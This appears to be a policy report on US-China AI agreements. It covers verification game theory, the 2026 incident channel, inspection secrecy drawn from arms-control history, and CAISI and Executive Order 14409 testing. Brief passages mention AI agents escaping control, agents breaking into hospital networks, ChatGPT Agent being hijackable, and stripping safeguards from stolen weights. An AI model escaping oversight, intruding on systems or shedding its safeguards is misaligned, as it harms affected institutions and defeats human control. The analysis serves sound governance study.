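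Chinese leaders do not seem to have made the same argument in public. At the White House in September, Xi described economic competition as a race without winners and losers, in which each side tries to catch up with the other, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*. *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (China Economic Net, 2026), a commentary in Chinese state media, criticised technology barriers and urged both countries to give up zero-sum thinking. China has good reason to talk this way, because it is behind and short of chips.

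Chinese negotiators were more suspicious in private, at least by American accounts. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a 2024 meeting in Switzerland. Four people who attended said the Chinese delegation dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

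China's version of the objection would therefore be that limits lock in the American lead. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that any talks are complicated because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

### How good the checks would have to be

A simple game shows how much checking an agreement needs. Suppose two states promise not to train models above a certain size, but each can secretly cheat. Let *R* be what a state gets if both keep the promise, *P* what it gets if both race, and *T* what it gets if it cheats undetected. The other side detects cheating with probability *p*, in which case the agreement collapses and both states get *P*.

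A state that keeps its promise gets *R*, assuming that the other does too. A state that cheats gets *P* with probability *p* and *T* with probability 1 − *p*. Keeping the promise is at least as good as cheating when

*R* ≥ *pP* + (1 − *p*)*T*

which rearranges to

*p* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

If *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and undetected cheating is worth 4, checks that catch one cheat in three make honesty worth as much as cheating. If undetected cheating is worth 10, the checks have to catch seven in nine, or about 78%.

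These two cases differ only in the size of the prize. A government that believes the winner takes everything should expect its rival to be strongly tempted to cheat, so it needs stronger verification before it can safely sign. "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" is a good reason to reject an agreement that rests on promises, but also a reason to want excellent inspectors in any agreement.

The American government can consistently reject both if it would rather race. The calculation assumes that *R* is greater than *P*, so that both states prefer mutual restraint to an open race. A state that expects to win may prefer the race, and then no chance of detection is high enough to make restraint worthwhile. Frudd reported that Trump told Fox News in November that the United States was "leading in AI by a lot". If he believes this, his real objection may be to holding back, even if China could be trusted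 to do the same. Better inspectors would help with Vance's doubt but would not address an objection to restraint itself.

The numbers also depend on what the states have agreed to. States give up a lot under a cap on training, so they can gain a lot by cheating. They give up much less if they agree to test each model before release, and a company that skipped the tests would save only a few weeks. If undetected cheating is worth 3.2 instead of 4, catching one cheat in eleven is enough to remove the incentive to cheat.

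### How errors, outsiders and accidents change the answer

The game leaves out much, some of which can be added. The table shows the detection rate needed under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Cheating worth 4 | Cheating worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 33% | 78% |
| Checks wrongly accuse an honest state 10% of the time | 40% | 80% |
| A third country keeps racing, so mutual restraint is worth 2 instead of 3 | 67% | 89% |
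| Racing risks accidents, which take 1 off the value of racing and of cheating | 0% | 67% |

False alarms barely change the required rate, but they can end the agreement. If inspectors have a 10% chance each year of wrongly accusing an honest state, and any accusation ends the agreement, the agreement has only a 59% chance of lasting five years.

A third country matters more, because if the United States and China held back while another country raced on, they would gain less from restraint and be more tempted to cheat. This is one reason to want a treaty with many members, although every new member is another state to check.

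Governments may also doubt each other's intentions. Suppose one government thinks there is a one in four chance that its rival will cheat whatever the risk of being caught, and it rates being left behind at −8. Without checks, signing is worth 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−8) = 0.25 to it, and racing is worth 1, so it doesn't sign. If checks catch seven cheats in nine, signing is worth 2. In this example, checks persuade the government to join even if they don't deter its rival from cheating.

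Fear of accidents, by contrast, reduces the need for checks. A system that escapes its developer's control could harm the country that built it as well as its rivals, so cheating is worth less to anyone who takes that danger seriously. In the table, this removes the need for any checks when the prize is small. By this reasoning, Trump's scepticism about the dangers of AI makes an agreement harder to police. A government that fears accidents can accept weaker checks, as long as it believes its rival also fears accidents.

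The game assumes that detection comes early enough for the honest state to catch up, an assumption that is hard to quantify. If inspectors uncover a secret training run a year late, the cheater keeps its head start, and even a high detection rate may not deter it.

### How much a few weeks of testing costs

The race argument also depends on how long checks take and how far behind the rival is. An outside evaluation takes two to four weeks, judging by METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5 and the EU's code of practice. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023.

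Suppose every American model had to wait four weeks for its test results. If a company trained its next model while it waited, each release would come four weeks late, but the lead would shrink only once, from seven months to about six. If the company could not start on the next model until testers had cleared the last one, the delays would add up, and the lead would be gone after seven or eight models.

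Testing before release normally delays only the release, because a company can go on using an unreleased model and training its successor. A rule that requires approval before training, like the one in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, could delay development itself. The objection is therefore much stronger against controls on training than against the testing that the Call demands. A test may hold up a release for longer if it finds a serious flaw, as it is meant to.

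The seven-month gap is an average for published models, and the gap between the best unreleased ones could be larger or smaller. American officials dispute that the race is close. Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind" in chips and had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chip it can buy under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened limits on chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. If the American lead depends on chips and is as large as Bessent suggests, four weeks of testing will not end it.

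Some of China's progress may depend on American models. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) mentions a White House memo in which Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. Releasing a model later also delays the copy if they work by collecting the answers of public models, but not if they steal model weights from a company's servers.

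An American testing rule would not burden only one side, because China requires its own companies to undergo security assessments. Those assessments deal largely with a chatbot's output, so they may take less time than tests for dangerous abilities.

What happened to companies that held models back points both ways:

- OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, spent months testing and adjusting it, and still had the best public model when it released it in March 2023.
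- Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022 and kept it for research. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and took most of the consumer market.
- In the spring of 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public because of its hacking abilities. By June the leaders of the G7 were discussing how their countries could get access to advanced American models.

Anthropic lost customers by holding back in 2022, but it still built some of the strongest models four years later. None of these three cases involved a halt to training, which would set a company back further. Companies are also more likely to wait when they expect to lose little by it, so the record may understate the harm of waiting.

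### What the two governments agreed to without a referee

The United States and China have still agreed on a few things that don't require inspectors. In November 2024, months after the failed meeting in Switzerland, Biden and Xi agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, but it showed little interest until the arrival of Mythos alarmed both governments, according to the Los Angeles Times.

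When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the American text, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
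|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, for "AI incidents" |

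The American and Chinese texts are nearly identical in substance, but the American one adds that the two leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese list of eight agreements does not include this. When reporters asked about it, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said only that China took the American position seriously and respected its choice of words. The two governments therefore gave different public accounts, in the same week, of whether they had agreed on a name, which is a reason to worry about what they might later report about a secret accident.

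Neither text defines an incident. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear what would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who also spoke to VOA, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

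Triolo also said that each government would first need a domestic system that makes its AI companies report serious incidents, because it cannot share incidents it does not know about. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and they would need technical staff to handle the notifications. He added that the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

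### What has happened since September

On 10 November Bessent said that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expects the two sides to exchange test methods, which is less than joint testing because neither would see the other's models or results.

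Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip limits, which China's foreign and commerce ministries had opposed. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two governments had not yet settled the details of the incident channel, according to *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, published that day by Brazil's Veja.

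Trump described the outcome in several ways. In his speech to the APEC summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal limits, but when the reporter asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). He told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and on 20 November he announced "joint guardrails".

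Bessent made the most specific claim, that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the talks includes this. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work in practice, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Compliance would also be very hard to check, because an outsider who sees a missile launch cannot tell whether an officer made the decision or merely clicked "approve". The presidents are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

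### What an incident channel can and cannot establish

If an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the American government if they had no warning. If Washington called within the hour and named the agent, the time and the addresses it used, the hospital could check these details against its records. A match would be good evidence that the intrusion happened as described. China would still have only Washington's word that it was an accident, although a government that had planned an attack would be less likely to report it so quickly.

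In the game, such a call reduces false alarms. If it cut the yearly chance of a wrongful accusation from 10% to 2%, the agreement's chance of lasting five years would rise from 59% to about 90%.

But the channel barely raises the chance of catching a cheat, because the cheat decides what to report. Silence could mean that nothing has gone wrong, that the company has not told its government, or that the government is hiding something. A caller can also report an accident without revealing how large a model it is training. Either side may refuse to answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

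The United States and the Soviet Union handled warnings and verification separately. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other at once of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon, without setting up inspections. When they limited their missiles a year later, each counted the other's launchers with its own satellites rather than relying on the other's reports.

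## The objection that inspectors would learn secrets

Satellites could count missile silos, but they can't show what a data centre is computing. To check a limit on AI, inspectors would probably have to go inside companies and their buildings, where they would also learn things unrelated to the limit. A government might refuse to let them in for this reason, even if it accepted everything else about independent oversight.

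### What an evaluator could learn

The table lists the main secrets, the least access that could expose each one, and whether the owner could recover from a leak.

| Secret | Least access that could expose it | Could the owner recover? |
|---|---|---|
| Ways around a model's safeguards | Prompts | Mostly, by fixing the flaw |
| The model's size and design | The probability of each possible next word | No, but the information soon goes out of date |
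| Training methods | Training records or interviews with staff | No, though rivals may work them out anyway |
| Weak points in the company's computer security | The systems that host the model | Yes, if the company hears of the leak in time |
| Military uses | Contracts, usage records or versions adapted for the armed forces | Partly, since plans can change |
| Location and layout of computing sites | Accounts of chip use, or visits | No, because a data centre can't move |
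| Model weights | Full access to the model, or to the machines that hold it | No, because nobody can recall a copy |

The most serious loss would be the model's weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief could remove the model's safeguards with some further training. The commercial damage would fade as newer models came out, but a stolen model that can help someone attack a hospital would remain dangerous for much longer.

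Some of the access evaluators most want is also the most useful to a thief. Uuk asks that the European Commission be able to test a model as it was before its developer added safety measures, because tests of the finished version may miss dangerous abilities. If that version leaked, anyone who obtained it could use it without having to remove safeguards.

The location of a large data centre is rarely secret, since satellites can photograph it. Its internal layout matters more, because a saboteur could use a plan of the power supply and cooling.

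Companies already trust many people with such secrets. Anthropic has given six METR researchers almost as much access as an employee has, so at least one developer can tolerate deep access by outsiders it has chosen. The objection is much stronger when the outsiders work, or might work, for a foreign government.

### When the least sufficient inspection is too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), explains why two states may fail to limit their weapons even when both would gain. Inspections need a high enough chance of detecting cheating to deter it, but they must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather attack or outbuild its rival than keep the agreement.

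In simplified form, the requirement that protects the inspected state is

*M*(*d*) + *H* ≤ *V*

Here *d* is the chance that inspections detect cheating, and *M*(*d*) is what the inspecting state could get by breaking the agreement and using what it has learned. *H* is what the host could get by expelling the inspectors and arming, and *V* is the total value the two states share if the agreement lasts. If *M*(*d*) + *H* is greater than *V*, no division of *V* can give each state as much as it could get by breaking the agreement. *M* rises with *d* because inspectors who see more also learn more that is useful in a conflict, which limits how much inspection the host can safely accept. If deterring cheating takes more inspection than that, no agreement is possible.

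If inspections reveal only whether the host is complying, an agreement is always possible in the model, however tempting it is to cheat, because the two states can make the inspections as thorough as they need. So the fear of cheating prevents agreement only when thorough inspections would also expose other secrets.

States can avoid the problem if they can watch each other without inspectors. In 1922 and 1930 the naval powers limited their battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could see them. The same governments failed to limit aircraft and armies, which would have needed inspections. A state may refuse inspection to hide a weakness. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks were. The Admiralty wrote in 1932 that some had fallen to "a dangerously low level" and that this was acceptable only while other countries did not know.

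The next table applies the idea, with invented numbers, to two states that agree to cap the size of training runs. The last column shows the host's loss if a rival learned everything the inspectors saw. The host will accept a loss of up to 6 in return for the agreement.

| What the host allows | Chance of exposing a breach | Host's loss if everything leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the rival relies on satellites and spies | 15% | 0 |
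| Prompts to finished models | 20% | 1 |
| Models' internals and further training | 30% | 3 |
| Training records and accounts of chip use | 45% | 5 |
| Weights, and inspectors in data centres | 85% | 9 |

In the game used earlier for the race objection, checks had to catch 33% of cheats when undetected cheating was worth 4. Training records would be enough for that, at a loss the host can accept. When undetected cheating was worth 10, checks had to catch 78%. Only inspectors in data centres could do that, and the loss of 9 is too high for the host to accept.

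The host may not expect everything to leak, however. If it puts the chance of a leak at one in two, its expected loss from the most intrusive inspection falls to 4.5 and the agreement becomes possible again. The agreement fails once the host puts that chance above two in three. The best argument for an independent referee is that it could reduce the chance of a leak, because it could look at everything and report only whether the host had complied. But Coe and Vaynman warn that a state may suspect such a referee of hiding a rival's cheating, or expect the rival's spies to infiltrate it.

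The theory fits the cases Coe and Vaynman chose, which include arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. That percentage measures how important the cases are, not how many failed agreements the theory explains. The theory also assumes that both states would like a deal if they could make it safe. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that this willingness has to come first and that it seems to be missing today. If a government would rather race, solving the problem of secrets won't persuade it to negotiate.

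### Where AI falls among dual-use technologies

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask why inspections work for some technologies with both civilian and military uses but not for others. They consider how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which determines how much inspectors need to see. They also consider how widely armies and the economy use the technology, because inspectors examining a widespread technology learn about many other things too.

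They applied these measures to 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed category over time:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships, aircraft: states rely on spying or limit where inspectors go |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections, which states can tolerate | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: the "dead zone" |

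Nuclear inspections are tolerable because they reveal little about the rest of a country's forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but their concern was limited to nuclear technology. In the dead zone, where inspectors need to see a lot and would learn about much else, the only agreement that Vaynman and Volpe found is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no effective means of verification.

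"Dual Use Deception" predicts that AI will fall in a "dead zone" for arms control, where inspections thorough enough to detect violations would also expose too many secrets. The signs that a system is military would be deep in its code, and armies and companies are adopting AI for so many purposes that access to one system could reveal weaknesses in others. This is a forecast, because the paper's 24 cases leave out technologies that only improve or support other weapons, and AI does both.

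The strength of this objection depends on what an agreement limits. It is strong against a ban on military AI, because inspectors would have to tell military uses from civilian ones and could learn secrets in the process. A cap on all large training runs would not require that distinction, and the data centres for such runs are big and fairly few. But it would also sacrifice civilian benefits. Coe and Vaynman give a similar example from the years between the world wars. A ban on all motor vehicles would have been easier to check than a ban on military ones, but it would have sacrificed far too many civilian benefits.

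Testing models before release, as the Call demands, avoids much of the difficulty. Testers check whether a model can help someone build a weapon, regardless of who the customer is. They still learn secrets about the model, but they do not need to enter a military base.

A technology can also move into or out of the dead zone. In 1964 the United States could not tell Soviet missiles from space rockets without inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had grown much larger, so the Americans stopped asking for inspections. Military AI could likewise become easier to recognise if armies trained specialised models on separate sites. But the American armed forces currently buy general-purpose models from companies that also sell them to everyone else.

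Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit behaviour instead. Two governments could agree that their AI agents will not break into hospitals, and a hospital would notice a violation without inspecting anyone's code, though only after the damage was done.

### Existing AI laws leave out defence

The EU and the Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 states, have both written rules on AI that exclude defence. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the system's purpose, not its owner, so it covers a private contractor's targeting software but not a chatbot that helps the public apply for army pensions. A commercial model that armies also buy should remain subject to the Act in its civilian uses.

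Article 3 of the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, places national defence entirely outside the convention. Governments do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, though these activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention also excludes most research on systems that are not yet available for use.

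As a result, these rules do not require any outsider to check whether an army has removed a model's safeguards, how the model behaves once it controls weapons or hacking tools, or what happened when it went wrong. If a hacking agent built for an intelligence service escaped as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, the damage could be just as great, but no evaluator would have tested it under the AI Act. Governments also decide largely for themselves what counts as national security, so they can use the exemption to hide embarrassing failures as well as real secrets.

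Excluding defence can still be sensible, because governments may not agree to any oversight otherwise. Coe and Vaynman point out that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Access to the bases could have given the United States targets for a future attack. That compromise worked better for nuclear weapons than it would for AI, because a bomb needs material from the plants that inspectors could watch, whereas an army with a copy of a model's weights can adapt the model and run it at a site that no inspector visits.

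### What major powers accept for military AI

The United States and Russia oppose moves toward binding rules on autonomous weapons. In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 156 to 5 for a resolution urging progress on an agreement, and both countries voted against it. The United States had supported a similar resolution two years earlier.

The split was wider at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, where only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the non-binding declaration. France, Germany and Britain endorsed it, but the United States and China did not, although both had backed the statement from the first such summit in 2023. The declaration calls for governments to test their systems, keep humans responsible for weapons and share information on their national oversight where their security allows, but it has no provision for outside inspection.

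That month the Pentagon also had a dispute with Anthropic. It wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the government moved to stop doing business with the company. If the Pentagon won't accept two limits from an American supplier, it is unlikely to accept foreign inspectors.

China talks more about restraint in military AI, but the organisation it founded in Shanghai deals only with civilian AI, as does the UN's scientific panel. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent reported an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions, but it includes no checks. So the major powers agree that outsiders should not examine their military systems.

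Most current proposals for overseeing civilian AI do not require access to military programmes, which weakens the secrecy objection. But the objection still applies in part, because an evaluator who finds a weakness in a commercial model may also have found one in the army's version of it.

### American spying through the UN inspections in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Many of UNSCOM's inspectors were experts lent by governments, including the US government.

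In January 1999, Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had what he considered convincing evidence that inspectors had helped the United States eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership. The Clinton administration admitted it had installed equipment to intercept coded radio messages between Iraq's security services, but said this was to help UNSCOM find hidden weapons. Scott Ritter, an American who had resigned as an inspector, told the Boston Globe that the United States had taken over the system and was no longer passing on what it learned. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, denied this.

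A report in March was worse for the United States. American technicians had installed equipment in 1996 to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its office in Baghdad. According to Gellman, they hid antennas in it, without UNSCOM's knowledge, to listen to Iraqi commanders. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, noted that this operation had nothing to do with UNSCOM's task of finding banned weapons. In CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman maintained that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM.

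Iraq's Special Security Organization both hid weapons programmes and guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors who questioned its staff about weapons would also have learned how it protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam at the time, and that information could have got him killed. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, report that almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved this organisation or sites like Saddam's palaces.

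Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. But senior American officials took its refusals of access as evidence that it still had weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that fully intrusive inspections would have reassured the United States and prevented the 2003 war. That is doubtful, because the American government may not have wanted to be reassured. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 with much wider powers and entered a presidential palace within a week of starting work, but the United States still invaded four months later.

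The case still shows that a referee's equipment can be compromised even when its staff are honest. A UN panel recommended in March 1999 that inspectors should be UN employees where possible, and UNSCOM's successor followed that advice. But UN employees can also spy, and the technicians who hid the antennas were not there to inspect. A referee for AI would have to worry about its laptops, testing software and cloud accounts as much as about its staff.

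### The biological weapons protocol of 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but does not provide for inspections. Its members spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to add declarations and visits. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator Donald Mahley rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors could learn secrets and that the inspections would fail anyway (Mahley, 2001, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*).

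Mahley argued that inspectors could learn a lot just by looking around a drug factory. They could tell from its capacity how large a market the company expected, and the arrangement of its equipment might help them work out how it kept costs down. If the company hid any of this, it would look guilty and could clear its name only by revealing its secrets. The dilemma was sharper for biodefence. A full list of American biodefence work would expose weaknesses, but allowing exemptions would let a country that was cheating hide its weapons work.

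He also doubted that inspectors would find anything. The United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands. Governments would declare only some of them, inspectors would visit only some of those, and most visits would take place in the countries least likely to cheat. The United States had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce reliable information.

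If that was true, protecting secrets better would not have saved the protocol. Mahley told the meeting that no changes to the text would make it acceptable. *United States Rejects Protocol* (Rissanen, 2001) described this as a double rejection, since the United States refused both the draft and further negotiations on it. The talks collapsed that summer.

Other American experts weighed the risks differently. Two weeks earlier, the former ambassador James Leonard testified at a congressional hearing that the protocol was imperfect but would make the United States safer. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (Mahley, 2001) set out the government's doubts at the same hearing.

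In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had secretly built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that the Pentagon had secretly assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment anyone could buy. Officials said both projects were defensive and legal, while critics thought the bomblet might violate the convention. The government did have real secrets, but some of them concerned whether it was complying, which is what inspectors would have asked about. A state has a good claim to protect secrets unrelated to an agreement, but a much weaker claim to protect those that bear on its compliance.

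Mahley's argument that inspections would fail is weaker for frontier AI than for biology, because a few companies train the largest models in a limited number of data centres. The argument about secrets is stronger for AI, because an inspector who copied a model's weights would have a working model, while one who saw a fermentation tank would still have to work out how to use it.

### Managed access and the president's right to refuse

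The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 allows any member to request a "challenge" inspection of any site in another member's territory. The host must let the inspectors in but may control what they see to protect its secrets, an arrangement the convention calls managed access.

According to IDSA (2013), an Indian defence research institute, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying, and must give access for the sole purpose of establishing the relevant facts. But it may protect sensitive installations and withhold confidential information. To do this, it can remove papers, cover equipment, switch off computers or limit the inspectors to a few rooms they choose at random. If it does not give full access, it must try to answer their question another way.

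Under managed access, the host may take up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. Traces of a chemical weapon can survive that delay, but a company could delete a model or move it abroad in an afternoon. An AI agreement would need a way to preserve records from the moment of an inspection request.

American law weakens the obligation further. The act Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the convention lets the president deny any inspection in the United States that "may pose a threat to the national security interests", according to the U.S. Code's *National security exception* (2019). The convention gives no member such a right. The president may also reject an individual inspector as a risk to national security or the country's economic well-being, and the U.S. Code bars courts from reviewing that decision.

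Other limits in the act are easier to defend. The U.S. Code's *Procedures for inspections* bars inspectors from examining prices, research data, patents and staff records unless the convention requires it. This protects business secrets while still letting inspectors check compliance with the convention. A similar rule for AI could let inspectors see how many chips a company used without seeing its customers' names.

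No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in its first 28 years, so it is hard to say how well these inspections protect secrets or catch cheats. Routine inspections of declared sites have gone ahead in the United States and elsewhere. But if another country requested a challenge inspection in the United States, the US president could refuse it as a danger to national security, and no one could establish whether the danger was real. Other members would then have good reason to claim the same right.

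### When secrecy is a pretext

An observer learns little from a refusal if honest states also have good reasons to refuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government thinks there is a one in four chance that its rival is cheating. If 90% of cheating states and 60% of honest ones would refuse an inspection, a refusal raises that chance only to one in three. If managed access protected secrets well enough that only 10% of honest states refused, a refusal would raise it to three in four. Better protection for secrets therefore makes it harder for cheating states to use secrecy as an excuse.

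An observer can also judge whether secrecy is a government's main concern by looking at what it offers in place of the inspections it rejects. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting American and Soviet inspectors go anywhere at any time to check limits on medium-range missiles. It later realised that it could not accept this on its own territory, but it kept negotiating and suggested a sensor at a factory gate that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of others. A government that wants an agreement and has secrets to protect behaves this way. In 2001 the United States promised new ideas for the Biological Weapons Convention but rejected every possible version of the protocol, which suggests that secrecy was not the deciding factor.

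Some secrets that inspectors might learn would harm the inspected organization rather than the country. The Soviet military had long resisted inspections in the name of national security. In the mid-1980s the political leadership concluded that the military mainly wanted to hide waste and incompetence, and it then accepted inspections. Outsiders could hardly have known the military's motive, and even Soviet leaders needed time to discover it. An AI company that asks its government to keep inspectors out may likewise be protecting its reputation, and the government is better placed than foreigners to find out whether it is.

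None of these signs is conclusive, because a state may want both to hide violations and to protect other secrets. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995, and later refused inspectors access to Saddam's palaces mainly to keep him safe. The palaces could plausibly have held evidence of weapons or information about his security, so an observer who had learned from the earlier deception would have misread the refusals as an attempt to hide weapons.

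The United States and China would have different things to hide from AI inspectors. The leading American companies mostly keep their models' weights private, so theft is a serious concern for them. Many Chinese companies publish theirs, so they could hardly object that an evaluator might steal them. But inspectors in a Chinese data centre might find out how few advanced chips it had, or that it had obtained some in breach of American export controls. Identical inspections would therefore reveal different secrets in the two countries, and each could reasonably suspect that the other had proposed rules that suited itself.

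However, secrecy can't explain every American refusal. The G7 group described in France's published statement would not have given foreigners a right to see American models, and the White House official who explained the refusal complained about bureaucracy, not secrets.

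## National testing bodies and company auditors as the accepted substitute

Governments that reject international oversight of AI still want to know what AI models can do. In 2026 the United States voted against the members of the UN's scientific panel and declined to join France's G7 group. That year it also signed testing agreements with three more AI developers and ordered its intelligence agencies to measure how well new models can hack. China requires companies to test a chatbot before the public can use it. Both governments accept testing as long as they control it. Whether this testing can reassure anyone else depends on who pays the testers, who grants them access and who decides what they may publish.

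### How CAISI's job changed in 2025

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their major models before and after release.

The Trump administration kept the office but changed its purpose. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He told it to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and assess foreign AI systems. He also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

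That last task can conflict with the others. If CAISI published a serious flaw in an American model, a foreign regulator could cite the finding to justify the kind of restriction CAISI is supposed to resist. CAISI may well report such flaws anyway, but a foreign official has some reason to wonder whether it would.

CAISI's testing has made at least one American product safer. In July 2025 it examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI reported that September that CAISI had found two new security flaws. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the agent could take control of the computer it was using about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Users in every country benefited, although no foreign government took part in the test.

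In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI also agreed to give CAISI early access to their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). CAISI still has no power to demand access to a model or delay its release.

### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which added a second, more secretive channel (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order directs several agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

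Developers can ask whether a model they are working on qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which they choose together with the government. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The EU's code of practice recommends about 30 days for most evaluations.

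All of this is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence or permit for new models. Yet ten days after Trump signed it, his government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic took the models offline. American developers can decline a test, but the government may still restrict their models.

There are good reasons to give this work to an intelligence agency. A test of whether a model can attack a power grid may contain instructions for attacking one. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the American government has things no private company can replicate, including classified intelligence, expertise in weapons of mass destruction and secure computers. An international body would also have trouble getting them. But the order's tests cover only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but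 good at designing pathogens would not become a "covered" model.

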